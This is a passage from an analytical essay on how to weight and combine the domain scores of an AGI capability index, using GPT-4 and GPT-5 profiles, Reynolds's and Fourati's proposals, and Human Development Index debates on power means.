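The claim that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 depends less on the choice of weights. Within the same wide limits, GPT-4 scores between 15.5% and 38.5%, so even its highest score is below GPT-5's lowest. The size of the gain is less certain. It is 30 points with equal weights, but ranges from 18 to 42 points within the limits.

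### Asking people, fitting data

The weighting method can greatly affect an index's results. Nardo and colleagues tried several methods on the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations index with eight indicators, such as patents, telephones and schooling. University enrolment received 13% of the weight when all indicators counted equally, 17% when factor analysis set the weights, 18% when experts divided points among the indicators, and 25% when experts compared indicators in pairs. Among 23 countries, Finland ranked first or joint first under every method, while Norway's rank ranged from 5th to 16th.

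In the simplest expert method, budget allocation, each expert divides a fixed number of points among the domains. It works best when people with different interests agree, as they did in 1991, when 400 German experts from industry and the environmental sector weighted indicators of air pollution very consistently. Nardo and colleagues warn that answers tend to become inconsistent with more than ten indicators, so the AGI Score is at the limit. Experts may also weight domains by urgency. AI researchers might give memory storage many points because models lack it, and then far fewer once somebody solves the problem, although its importance to human ability would not have changed.

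Comparing domains in pairs makes inconsistent answers easier to catch. In the analytic hierarchy process, experts say which of two domains is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9. Ten domains have 45 pairs, but nine well-chosen comparisons would be enough to calculate the weights. The other 36 can be used to check whether an expert has, for example, put memory above vision, vision above speed and speed above memory. Experts are still judging importance, but a weighted sum uses their answers as exchange rates between domains. Nardo and colleagues describe this as a common misunderstanding.

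Conjoint analysis, a technique from market research, avoids that mismatch. Experts choose between whole profiles, and a statistician infers the weights from their choices. For an AGI index, experts might judge whether a system with 10 points for mathematics and 0 for memory storage is closer to a well-educated adult than one with 7 and 3. This seems the best way of asking people, because it presents them with the actual trade-off. It needs many respondents and many choices from each. Some experts may also refuse to trade at all because they think no amount of mathematics makes up for having no memory, and a weighted sum can't represent that view.

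Statistical methods derive weights from the data, without asking for anyone's opinion. Principal component analysis, which Krakauer used to look for a general factor, can also supply weights. It gives the highest weights to domains that vary a lot and move together. It is most useful when several indicators partly measure the same thing, because it corrects for the overlap. But small technical decisions can change the weights drastically. In the Technology Achievement Index, university enrolment got 18% of the weight with one method of extracting the factors and 2% with another.

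The larger problem is that such weights reflect the data and not what the index is supposed to mean. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, note that they are hard to interpret or explain, and that the OECD dropped them from an index of market regulation in favour of something simpler. In an AI index, they would hide gaps in the models' abilities. If we fit a component to the raw domain scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, it weights each domain by how much the two models differ on it. Reasoning gets 23%, while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed get no weight because their scores didn't change. GPT-5 then scores 73% and GPT-4 scores 20% (our calculation). Two models are far too few for a serious analysis, but a larger sample would also give memory storage no weight if every model in it scored 0.

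An index-maker can also use regression to find the domain weights that best predict an outcome, such as the share of freelance projects each model completes. This is attractive if there are many models and users care mainly about that outcome. But regression can't reliably separate the effects of domains that are closely correlated, as the tests in Ilić and Gignac's study were. It also can't estimate ten weights from two profiles, or any weight for a domain in which all the scores are 0. Nardo and colleagues report a more basic objection, that an index would be unnecessary if one outcome captured the whole concept. They still consider regression useful for checking weights set by other means.

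Economic value seems a natural basis for weights if the threshold concerns jobs. An index-maker could use wages in at least two ways, weighting each ability by the total wages of the jobs that need it or by how much more employers pay for it. Almost every job requires people to remember what happened yesterday, so memory storage would get a large weight under the first method. It would get almost none under the second, since nearly every applicant has it. AI can also change wages. If machine translation lowered translators' wages, the weight on language could fall just as AI systems mastered it, and their scores would drop without any of them getting worse. Wages would also be the wrong basis for the AGI Score, which is meant to measure progress toward human-level rather than economy-level AI.

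The most generous method gives each system the weights that suit it best. Economists first proposed this "benefit of the doubt" approach for comparing countries' economic performance, where a country's strengths may reflect its priorities. A government can't complain about the weights, because no others would raise its score. In the usual version, each system's score is compared with the highest score any system gets under the same weights. With no limits on the weights, GPT-4 would tie with GPT-5, because all of its weight could go to speed, where both models have 3 points.

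Measuring against the fixed threshold and keeping each weight between 5% and 15% gives more sensible maximums of 70.5% and 38.5% for the two models. These are useful as ceilings, because anyone who claims that GPT-5 was 80% of the way to AGI on this profile has to defend weights outside those limits. The maximums make poor scores, because the method sets weights separately for each system and gives the least weight to whatever that system lacks.

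### Reynolds's weights and the missing memory

The best-developed alternative to the AGI Score's equal weights is Reynolds's proposal of October 2025, which starts from GPT-5's most obvious gap. He compares a slow system, which can still learn and reason given time, with one that can't store memories and so can't build on experience at all. Equal weights nevertheless take off the same number of points for both failures.

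Reynolds argues that general intelligence is a cluster of abilities together with the mechanisms that keep them together, much as reproduction and shared ancestry keep the traits of a species together. On this view, a domain deserves more weight if it is more central to the cluster. His formula is:

*weight = λ × human factor loading + (1 − λ) × structural role*

The loadings come from tests of people, and structural role is a judgement about how much other abilities depend on a given one. Reynolds scales each set of values to sum to 1 and lets λ range from 0.6 to 0.9, so the human data always count for more. He describes the resulting weights as illustrative. We apply them to GPT-5 in the table.

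| Domain | Reynolds's weight | GPT-5's points with equal weights | GPT-5's points with Reynolds's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 13% | 9 | 11.7 |
| Reading and writing | 12% | 10 | 12.0 |
| Mathematics | 13% | 10 | 13.0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 14% | 7 | 9.8 |
| Working memory | 12% | 4 | 4.8 |
| Long-term memory storage | 7% | 0 | 0.0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 7% | 4 | 2.8 |
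| Visual processing | 8% | 4 | 3.2 |
| Auditory processing | 8% | 6 | 4.8 |
| Speed | 6% | 3 | 1.8 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **57** | **63.9** |

Under Reynolds's weights, GPT-5's score rises to about 64%. This is odd, because he had objected that equal weights give too high a score to a system without memory. Part of the explanation is that his weights make storage, the ability GPT-5 lacks, count for less. Storage and retrieval together have 14% of the weight, as much as reasoning, but storage alone has only 7%.

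That explains only a small part of the rise. If we cut storage to 7% and share out the freed 3 percentage points equally, GPT-5 scores 58.9%. Most of the rise comes from knowledge, literacy, mathematics and reasoning, whose combined weight goes from 40% to 52%. These abilities have high loadings in people, and they are also the ones in which language models are strongest. GPT-5 would return to 57% if storage had a weight of about 17% and the other weights stayed in proportion.

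Factor loadings are a poor guide to the importance of an ability that a system lacks completely. They measure how differences between people correlate, and almost everyone in the human samples can store memories. Similarly, having a heart doesn't correlate with athletic ability, because everybody has one. Reynolds acknowledges that loadings are only correlations and says he uses them because nobody can ethically disable a person's memory to measure the effects.

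The weights also fit badly with the rest of his paper. He describes storage as "clearly upstream" of other abilities and elsewhere groups it with reasoning as a domain with a high loading. Yet its 7% weight is less than an equal share and only one percentage point more than the weight for speed, the domain he contrasts it with. With these weights, raising the speed score from zero to full marks offsets losing 86% of the available marks for storage.

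#### What the argument from centrality would need

The missing evidence would have to come from experiments on machines. Reynolds proposes taking a system that has some ability, weakening that ability by a known amount, and measuring how far performance falls in the other domains. Researchers could also strengthen the ability and see whether the other abilities become more stable. GPT-5 can't be used for the first experiment because it has no memory storage to weaken.

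Reynolds also makes a testable prediction about two groups of models that reason equally well in a single session but differ in how well they retain what they learn. After a 72-hour break, and without access to the earlier conversation, the group with poor retention should do much worse on new problems that require several steps of reasoning. If it does just as well, storage is less central to reasoning than he thinks. GPT-5's 7 points for reasoning show that a model can do fairly well on such tests without any storage, though Reynolds would reply that the tests measure performance only at one moment.

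A positive result still wouldn't show how much weight storage should get. If poor storage lowers a system's scores for reasoning and planning, the index already includes the damage, and a higher weight for storage would count it twice. The case for extra weight is stronger if the other tests miss the damage, perhaps because each test fits into one session, but longer tests would then be a more direct remedy.

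If memory storage is strictly necessary for general intelligence, as Reynolds's opening argument suggests, no ordinary weight can make it a requirement. A system with no storage and full marks on everything else would still score 100% minus the weight for storage. To keep that score below 50%, storage would need more than half of the total weight, and the index would then measure little besides memory.

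Reynolds recommends publishing the equally weighted score alongside his own. He treats a difference of more than 10 points as a sign that the profile is uneven and the weights matter, and a difference of less than 5 as harmless. GPT-5's difference is 7 points, between the two thresholds. Publishing both scores is sensible even if readers reject his weights, but the comparison covers only part of the possible range of weights, because his differ from equal weights by at most 4 percentage points in any domain.

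### Nominal weight and effective importance

A domain's nominal weight is its weight in the formula, and its effective importance is how much it changes the index from one system to another. Paruolo and colleagues measure effective importance as the fraction by which the index's variance would fall, on average, if every system had the same score in that domain. When the relationship between the domain's score and the index is linear, this fraction equals their squared correlation.

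They give the example of a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, giving each a third of the weight. If the three scores are uncorrelated but publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the other two, publications account for 78% of the variance in the ratings, and teaching and administration for only 11% each (our calculation). The dean can fix this by rescaling the scores to have the same variance. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each then has an importance of 66%, compared with 23% for publications. (The figures can add up to more than 100% because correlated scores share some of their influence.) A productive researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as research.

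Published indices have the same problem. The weights in the 2009 Human Development Index ranged from 11% for school enrolment to 33% each for income and life expectancy. But all four indicators were strongly correlated, and holding any one of them constant would have cut the variance of the index by roughly 80%. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two of the five components each had a nominal weight of 2/7. Holding one constant would have cut the variance by 67%, and holding the other constant by only 9%, because some components were negatively correlated.

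Choosing different weights often can't solve this. For five indices, Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would give each component its declared importance. In four of them, at least one weight had to be negative, so doing better on that component would lower the total. The Sustainable Society Index needed no negative weights, but its two components that were meant to be equally important would have needed weights of 16% and 41%.

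The AGI Score has only two official profiles, too few to estimate correlations, but they show that a domain's influence can differ greatly from its nominal weight. All ten domains have a weight of 10%, yet reasoning contributed the most to the 30-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, at 7 points. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, which together have 30% of the nominal weight, contributed nothing to it.

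In a university ranking, a component with no influence on the scores is a defect, because the ranking exists to tell universities apart. An index of progress also has to show what is missing. Storage accounts for none of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained, but for 10 of the 43 points it still lacks, more than any other domain. Changing the weights can't make storage influential while every system scores 0 on it, and removing it for lack of influence would raise GPT-5's score to 63%. An index-maker should therefore publish each domain's weight alongside the points gained since the previous model and the points still missing.

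If models that do well in one domain tend to do well in all of them, almost any weights will rank the models in the same order, as with the Human Development Index. The weights can still change the share of the distance to the threshold that each model has closed. For example, if every model had the same strong and weak domains, shifting weight toward the strong ones would raise all of their shares.

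### Are equal weights neutral?

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights "to prioritize breadth", and these weights limit how much a few strong domains can raise a system's score. A system with full marks in five of the ten domains and zero in the others scores 50%, while the most favourable weights between 5% and 15% would give it 75%. Equal weights are also easy to check, because a reader can add up the ten numbers and try different weights. They also avoid false precision. Reynolds's list gives mathematics 13% and literacy 12%, but no study of AI systems could currently justify the one-point difference.

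These are good reasons to use equal weights as a convention, but as Nardo and colleagues point out, equal weighting is still a judgement about what the weights should be. On the AGI Score, it lets a 3-point gain in speed offset a 3-point loss in reasoning. The weight each ability gets also depends on how the index-maker divides abilities into domains.

The AGI Score weights its domains equally, but the abilities within a domain can have different weights. In the hearing domain, transcribing speech is worth 4 points and a sense of rhythm is worth 1. Transcription also counts twice as much as all of calculus, which is worth 2 points. Readers are less likely to notice unequal weights at this level than between domains.

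I'd still keep equal weights for the headline figure, because the alternatives depend on evidence that researchers don't yet have.

Fitted weights need many more profiles, and human factor loadings provide little information about abilities that only machines lack. The headline score should still come with its range. GPT-5 scores 57% with equal weights, but its score ranges from 43.5% to 70.5% if each domain's weight can be lowered or raised by half.

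## Combining the domains into one number

Some readers think a system without long-term memory storage can't be more than halfway to general intelligence, however good it is at everything else. A weighted sum can't express this view unless memory storage gets at least half the weight. These readers need an aggregation rule that doesn't let strengths make up for weaknesses at a fixed rate.

### Power means

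The most common rules belong to one family, the power means. For *n* equally weighted domains with scores *s₁* to *sₙ*, the formula is

*index = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)*

The exponent *p* controls compensability, the degree to which a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. With *p* = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of 1/*s* over all the domains. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

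Suppose a system scores 90% in one domain and 10% in another. The table gives its index under each rule and shows how the index changes if the system gains 10 percentage points in either domain (our calculation).

| Rule | Scores of 90% and 10% | Weak domain rises to 20% | Strong domain rises to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 30% | 42% | 32% |
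| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 18% | 33% | 18% |
| Minimum | 10% | 20% | 10% |

A balanced system with 50% in both domains scores 50% under every rule. It ties with the uneven system on the arithmetic mean and beats it on the other three. In *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019) give this penalty for inequality as a reason to prefer the geometric mean. They also like that each further gain in a domain adds less than the one before, so builders can't raise the index indefinitely by improving what a system already does well.

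### When a strength can make up for a weakness

Compensation is reasonable when a strong ability can substitute for a weak one. A system with poor hearing can work from a transcript if it reads well. Similarly, in Khoja and Hiscott's example, a model holds a long text in working memory instead of storing what it has learned, although this only works for short jobs. Compensation is also reasonable when the tasks are separate. If a company wants help with translation and bookkeeping, bad bookkeeping doesn't make the translations worse.

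A missing ability blocks the whole task when every step has to succeed. Suppose a task has two independent steps, and a system gets the first right 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. It will finish the task only 9% of the time, even though its average success rate on the two steps is 50%. The geometric mean of the two rates is 30%, and a system that got each step right 30% of the time would also finish the task 9% of the time.

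Most work falls somewhere between these cases. As a rough illustration, treat each of GPT-5's domain scores as its chance of doing that domain's part of a task, and assume the chances are independent. GPT-5 would then succeed on 57% of tasks that need one domain, 31% that need two, 17% that need three, and none that need all ten (our calculation, averaging over every combination of domains). The right amount of compensation therefore depends on how many abilities a typical task needs at once. Most of the AGI Score's tests target one ability at a time, so they can't be used to determine that amount.

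In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati argues that the AGI Score allows far too much compensation between domains. He thinks general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", or consistently high competence in every essential domain. He points out that in people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, and that the weakest component of a complex engineered system often limits the whole. He also cites the finding that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, but this is weaker support, since two abilities can be correlated without either depending on the other.

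### Fourati's coherence measure

Fourati first replaces any score of zero with a tiny positive number, called a floor, because the geometric and harmonic means would otherwise be zero. He then calculates the power mean at evenly spaced exponents from −1 to 1, rather than at a single exponent, and averages the results. On a graph of the power mean against the exponent, this average is the area under the curve divided by the width of the range.

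Fourati stops at an exponent of −1 because stricter rules leave almost nothing to measure. The minimum, for example, changes only when a system's weakest domain improves. He also thinks the arithmetic mean exaggerates progress because it ignores how abilities depend on one another. The table gives his results.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
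| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

Fourati used an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5 had 58 points instead of 57. With the current profile, the same procedure gives 23% instead of 24% (our calculation).

On this measure, GPT-5 is less than a quarter of the way to AGI but more than three times as far along as GPT-4. On the arithmetic mean, it is about twice as far along as GPT-4. A stricter rule can therefore make the remaining distance look longer and recent progress look faster.

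When an index averages over exponents, the choice of range determines how much compensation it allows. GPT-5 would have scored 45% if Fourati had averaged from 0 to 1, and 16% if he had averaged from −2 to 1 (our calculation). He fairly describes his range, −1 to 1, as moderate, but he gives no evidence that general intelligence corresponds to this range in particular.

#### The test on 17 benchmarks

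Fourati then took four models' results on 17 benchmarks from Google DeepMind's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro and applied the measure to them. The benchmarks cover areas such as science, mathematics, coding, reading charts, understanding video and finding information in long documents. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest coherence score, 67%. Its arithmetic mean is 72% (our calculation), so the stricter measure lowers its score by only 5 percentage points, compared with 34 for GPT-5 in the first test. The floor made no difference because none of the four models scored zero on any benchmark.

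The benchmark results also show that the choice of rule can change a ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has an arithmetic mean of 58.2%, slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 56.5%. On the geometric mean, Claude leads by 42% to 40% (our calculation). The main reason is that Claude scored 36.2% on a test of locating items on a computer screen, while GPT-5.1 scored only 3.5%. Whether that weakness should put GPT-5.1 behind depends on how much of a system's work requires using a screen.

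The 67% for Gemini 3 Pro doesn't mean it was almost three times as close to AGI as GPT-5, because the 17 benchmarks don't test long-term memory storage, the domain in which GPT-5 scored zero. Fourati warns that a percentage can reflect progress toward AGI only if the tests cover every essential ability. He also writes that a system with a bottleneck in an essential ability can't be described as having achieved a given fraction of AGI. If so, his 24% measures how uneven and incomplete GPT-5's abilities are and isn't a corrected version of the 57%.

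### What a single zero does

GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean is zero whatever it scores in the other domains, unless a positive floor replaces the zero. The mean then depends almost entirely on that floor, which is chosen rather than measured.

Fourati sets a floor of 0.000001 in both his main text, which scores from 0 to 100, and his appendix, which scores from 0 to 1. Only the 0-to-1 scale reproduces his geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, so the floor is 0.0001% of full marks. On the 0-to-100 scale, the floor would be a hundred times lower and the geometric mean would be 10%. The next table uses the current 57-point profile to show how GPT-5's results change with the floor (our calculation).

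| Floor for a score of zero | Geometric mean | Fourati's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 28% |
| 0.0001% | 15% | 23% |
| None | 0% | 22% |

The 24% has the same problem in a milder form. Lowering the floor toward zero can't take the average to zero, because GPT-5's scores in the other nine domains keep the arithmetic mean and the other rules with positive exponents above zero. But raising the floor from 0.0001% to 1% lifts the average from 23% to 36%, even though GPT-5's memory is no better.

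Fourati describes the floor as a minimal detectable level of competence, or the noise in a measurement. On that interpretation, 0.0001% is much too low, because a test would need about a million questions to distinguish that level of ability from none. With a test of a hundred questions, 1% is closer to what a grader could detect, so a score of 36% would be easier to defend than one of 24%.

The zero has a large effect even if everyone agrees on the floor. Under every rule with an exponent well below 0, a single zero brings the result close to zero, so roughly half of Fourati's range of exponents adds almost nothing to his measure. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score 38% on his measure, compared with 90% on the AGI Score. If GPT-5 gained one point for memory storage, his measure would rise from 23% to 48%, and the AGI Score from 57% to 58% (our calculation).

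Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that gains 3 points for storage and nothing else. He finds that the measure rises sharply (to 54% on the current profile) and concludes that a modest gain in the weakest ability can increase coherence disproportionately. The size of this jump comes from the formula, and Fourati has no data on how much more a model can do after gaining those 3 points. His conclusion may still be true of real systems, since some memory is much more useful than none.

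The division into domains matters for the same reason. Merging long-term memory storage and retrieval into one domain would leave GPT-5 with no zeros. By our calculation, its geometric mean would rise from 15% to 54% and Fourati's average from 23% to 54%, while the arithmetic mean would rise by only about 4 percentage points. A rule meant to penalize GPT-5's lack of memory heavily does so only if memory storage is a separate domain.

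Fourati calls 24% an upper bound because Hendrycks and colleagues also use a weighted sum within each domain. When he replaces these sums with geometric means, GPT-5's score for hearing drops from 60% to about 1%, because it failed the tests of rhythm, music and the sounds within words. GPT-4's score for general knowledge falls from 80% to 6% because it scored zero on culture, one of five equally weighted parts. If the minimum score for each part were 1%, it would fall only to 40% (our calculation). Having 6% of an educated adult's general knowledge seems implausibly low for a model with full marks in common sense, science, social science and history.

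An index-maker can use different rules to combine scores within domains and between them. An arithmetic mean is reasonable within a domain, where the tests are often partly interchangeable measures of one ability, but it is harder to justify between domains. For example, according to Our World in Data's *Human Development Index*, the index's education score is the arithmetic mean of two measures of schooling, but the index combines education with health and income through a geometric mean.

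The baseline can also create zeros. Chojecki combines the ten axes of his scale for autonomous AI with a weighted geometric mean, and by default a score of 0 on each axis represents the level of a strong existing system. Without a floor, a system that improves greatly on nine axes but only matches the existing one on the tenth would score 0 overall. The geometric mean is therefore a poor choice when the baseline is set at today's performance.

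### All the rules agree at the threshold

If domain scores are capped at 100%, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means and the minimum each equal 100% if and only if every domain is at 100%. Fourati therefore agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about which systems count as AGI, as long as the threshold is 100%, and disagrees only about how far the other systems are from it.

Without a cap of 100% on each domain, a system could score 150% in mathematics and 50% in memory and still have an arithmetic mean of 100%. With the cap, a system with amnesia could score at most 90%, so a critic would be wrong to say that the AGI Score would classify it as an AGI. The criticism does apply to statements about distance, such as the claim that GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI.

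The agreement disappears when the threshold is below 100%. Khoja's forecast, for example, is for a score above 95%. The table shows our calculation of how low one domain's score can be when the other nine have full marks and the total is exactly 95% or 90%.

| Rule | Weakest domain possible at 95% | Weakest domain possible at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50% | 0% |
| Geometric mean | 60% | 35% |
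| Harmonic mean | 66% | 47% |
| Minimum | 95% | 90% |

With an arithmetic mean, a model could score 95% overall with only 50% on memory storage. Low scores reduce geometric and harmonic means more, but these means still allow a serious weakness. Setting a pass mark in each domain is therefore a more reliable way to guarantee a minimum level of every ability than changing the type of mean.

If someone only wants to know whether a system has reached the threshold, the choice of rule therefore doesn't matter at 100%, and below 100% a pass mark can replace the rule. The choice matters most for the share of the gap closed, which is usually the headline figure.

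### Which means suit which scales

Measurement theory offers a test that is separate from the question of what general intelligence requires. An index should rank two situations in the same order regardless of the units used to measure them.

*Meaningful environmental indices* (Ebert and Welsch, 2004) works out which rules pass this test. Welsch illustrates the problem in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* with pollution in the Netherlands. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, and phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean fell from 258 to 255, which looks like an improvement. But scientists can also express phosphorus as the amount of nitrogen that would do the same damage, which makes the phosphorus figures ten times as large. The mean then rises from 1,635 to 1,650, and the same pollution seems to have got worse.

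The geometric mean falls in both cases, from 253.5 to 249.0 with phosphorus and from 801.6 to 787.4 with nitrogen. Changing the unit of one variable multiplies the geometric mean by the same factor in both years, so it can't change which year has the higher mean.

The general results depend on which changes of scale are legitimate:

- If every variable has a true zero but its own unit, as with weights of different pollutants, the geometric mean gives a consistent order.
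- If all the variables share a unit, so that anyone who rescales one has to rescale the rest, the arithmetic mean gives a consistent order, even if their zeros are arbitrary.
- If they share a unit and also have true zeros, the whole family of power means does.
- If every variable has its own unit and its own arbitrary zero, as temperatures can, no mean works. The only consistent order follows one variable and ignores the others.

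Normalised domain scores share a common unit, running from 0 to 1, because the index-maker chose anchors that define it. Anyone who accepts those anchors may combine the scores with any power mean. Welsch notes that choosing such reference values always involves some arbitrariness, and a reader who disputes an anchor is in effect proposing a different unit or a different zero.

Disputes about the upper anchor are less likely to affect the ranking if the index uses the geometric mean. Suppose the lower anchor is zero and critics want to raise the human standard in mathematics by a quarter. If no system's score was at the cap, every mathematics score falls by a fifth and every system's geometric mean falls by an equal percentage, so the ranking stays the same, whereas it could change under the arithmetic mean.

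The choice of lower anchor, however, can change which system ranks higher on a geometric mean. In an invented example, system X scores 30% on a multiple-choice test and 80% on an open-ended one, and system Y scores 50% and 45%. X leads on the geometric mean by 49% to 47%. If the multiple-choice test has four options, correcting for guesses lowers the scores on that test to 7% for X and 33% for Y, and Y then leads by 39% to 23%. On the arithmetic mean, X leads both before and after the correction. This sensitivity of the geometric mean is a serious weakness in an AI index, because systems often have some scores near the bottom of the scale, where a small shift in the zero has the largest effect.

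Passing the test of units isn't enough to justify a share, either, because Ebert and Welsch's results concern only the order of two situations. For example, the power mean with an exponent of 0.5 averages the square roots of the domain scores and squares the result, which puts GPT-5 at 49%. Without the final squaring, GPT-5 would be at 70% (our calculation), although both versions imply the same trade-offs between domains. Even complete agreement about how far domains can compensate for one another therefore doesn't determine the share.

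### The Human Development Index's change of mean

The best-known index to have changed its rule is the Human Development Index (HDI). Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the formulas side by side. Until 2010, the HDI was the arithmetic mean of a country's scores for life expectancy, schooling and income. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) then replaced it with the geometric mean:

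*old HDI = (life expectancy + schooling + income) / 3*

*new HDI = (life expectancy × schooling × income)^(1/3)*

UNDP wanted to end what economists call perfect substitutability, in which the value of a gain in health doesn't depend on how healthy a country already is. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez, the head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, gives the example of a country that has just had an HIV epidemic. It should surely care more about improving health than before, but under the old formula its priorities would stay the same.

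In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), the economist Martin Ravallion calculated how much extra annual income per person would keep a country's HDI constant under the new formula if life expectancy fell by one year. It was about $9,000 in the richest countries and 51 cents in Zimbabwe. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents a year and shortened lives by a year would therefore have raised its HDI.

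The value of a year of life was more than 17,000 times as high in the richest country as in the poorest, although income was only 460 times as high. This was mainly because of the geometric mean, which lowered the value of longevity in all but 8 of the 169 countries. In a geometric mean, doubling a very small score makes up for halving a large one. Zimbabwe's income score was close to the bottom of the scale, so a few cents of extra income could offset the loss of a year of life there.

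Rodríguez replied that Ravallion had misread the index. The HDI measures people's capabilities, meaning their opportunities to build a life they value, and doesn't put a price on life. An extra dollar adds almost nothing to capabilities in a rich country and a good deal in a poor one, so the ratio between the two should be large. He also argued that the change made little difference overall. Africa's average HDI was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

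This is a good defence of giving more credit for income in poor countries, but it doesn't explain why a year of life should count for so little there. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) also found it inconsistent to call trade-offs irrelevant while defending a new formula because it improved substitution, since substitution is about trade-offs. He agreed that it was wrong to treat the domains as perfect substitutes in the old formula, but argued that UNDP could have fixed this without such extreme values by using an index that the economist Satya Chakravarty proposed in 2003.

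*The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, a later article in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, finds that Chakravarty's alternative indices give more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but less sensible rankings of countries. UNDP kept the geometric mean, which is still the formula in its *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025).

The moral part of Ravallion's objection doesn't carry over to AI. It is disturbing to value a year of life at 51 cents, but nobody is wronged if an index undervalues a point for mathematics. The arithmetic still applies in full. If GPT-5 scored 1% for memory storage instead of zero, raising that score to 2% would make up for halving its mathematics score on the geometric mean. UNDP and Fourati both chose stricter rules to stop strengths from hiding weaknesses, but under these rules a trivial gain in a domain near zero can offset a large loss in a strong domain.

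An index-maker considering a geometric mean should calculate how many points gained in one domain would offset a point lost in another, using the scores of real systems, especially the lowest scores. The arithmetic mean's one-for-one trade is crude, but it is the same at every score and easy for readers to see.

### Publishing the profile without a total

No rule for weighting the domains gives weights that everyone has reason to accept, so an index-maker can leave out the total. Nardo and colleagues quote a description of two schools of thought on this choice. The "aggregators" want a bottom line because they think it captures something real and attracts the attention of journalists and policymakers. The "non-aggregators" would stop at a good set of indicators because they consider any method of weighting them arbitrary.

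For GPT-5, this would mean publishing the ten domain scores together with the lowest one, which is 0% for memory storage. The lowest score shows a weakness that an average can hide, and it needs no weights or exponent. It still depends on the list of domains, since merging storage with retrieval would raise it to 20%. It is also a poor measure of progress, because GPT-4's lowest score was 0% too. The number of zeros is more useful for tracking progress, since it fell from four in GPT-4 to one in GPT-5.

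A profile alone can't rank two systems when each is ahead in some domains. For many purposes, though, neither system is better overall, since a buyer who needs good hearing should probably choose a different one from a buyer who needs good mathematics.

Publishing ten domain scores without a total will attract less attention than publishing one number. Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi (2011), in *The HDI 2010*, attribute the HDI's popularity to its simplicity. Journalists can also add up the ten scores themselves, and they may not mention that they chose an arithmetic mean. An index-maker who expects this would do better to publish the arithmetic mean as a count of points, directly beside the lowest domain score, as in "57 of 100 points, with 0 of 10 for memory storage."

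Forecasters can do without a total by asking when a model's lowest domain score will pass 90%, instead of when its total will pass 95%. A model without long-term memory can't meet the lowest-score condition.

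## How far the result depends on the index-maker's choices

An index-maker chooses a threshold, a list of domains, anchors, weights and an aggregation rule, and critics can object to each choice separately. But changing the choices one at a time can be misleading, because one choice can alter the effect of another. For example, lowering the floor for zero scores from 1% to 0.1% reduces GPT-5's geometric mean by 8 points. If the index-maker has merged memory storage and retrieval into one domain, the same change has no effect, because the profile no longer contains a zero.

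### Testing choices in combination

Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed two techniques for checking composite indices. Uncertainty analysis shows how much the result varies when all the choices vary together, and sensitivity analysis divides that variation among the choices. In practice, an index-maker takes five steps:

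1. List the options for each choice that a reasonable person might defend.
2. Give each option a probability. Equal probabilities will do if there is no reason to favour any option.
3. Calculate the index for every combination of options, or for a large random sample if there are too many.
4. Report the spread of the results.
5. Work out how much of the variance in the results comes from each choice.

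The last step uses each choice's first-order effect and total effect. The first-order effect is the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if everyone agreed on that choice. (Paruolo and colleagues use the same quantity to measure a domain's effective importance.) The total effect is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if everyone agreed on all the other choices. It is larger than the first-order effect when the choice interacts with others, meaning that its effect depends on them.

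The memory example is small enough to work through. The table shows GPT-5's geometric mean with equal weights (our calculation).

| | Floor of 1% | Floor of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and retrieval separate | 38.6% | 30.6% |
| Storage and retrieval merged | 53.6% | 53.6% |

If everyone agreed on the floor, the variance of these four results would fall by only 4% on average, which is the floor's first-order effect. If everyone agreed on the domains instead, 8% of the variance would remain on average, which is the floor's total effect. The decision to merge has a first-order effect of 92% and a total effect of 96%.

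According to the OECD handbook, people who want to reduce the variance should first settle the choice with the largest first-order effect. They can set a choice arbitrarily only if its total effect is zero, because a choice that does little on its own may still matter in combination with others.

### A country index put to the test

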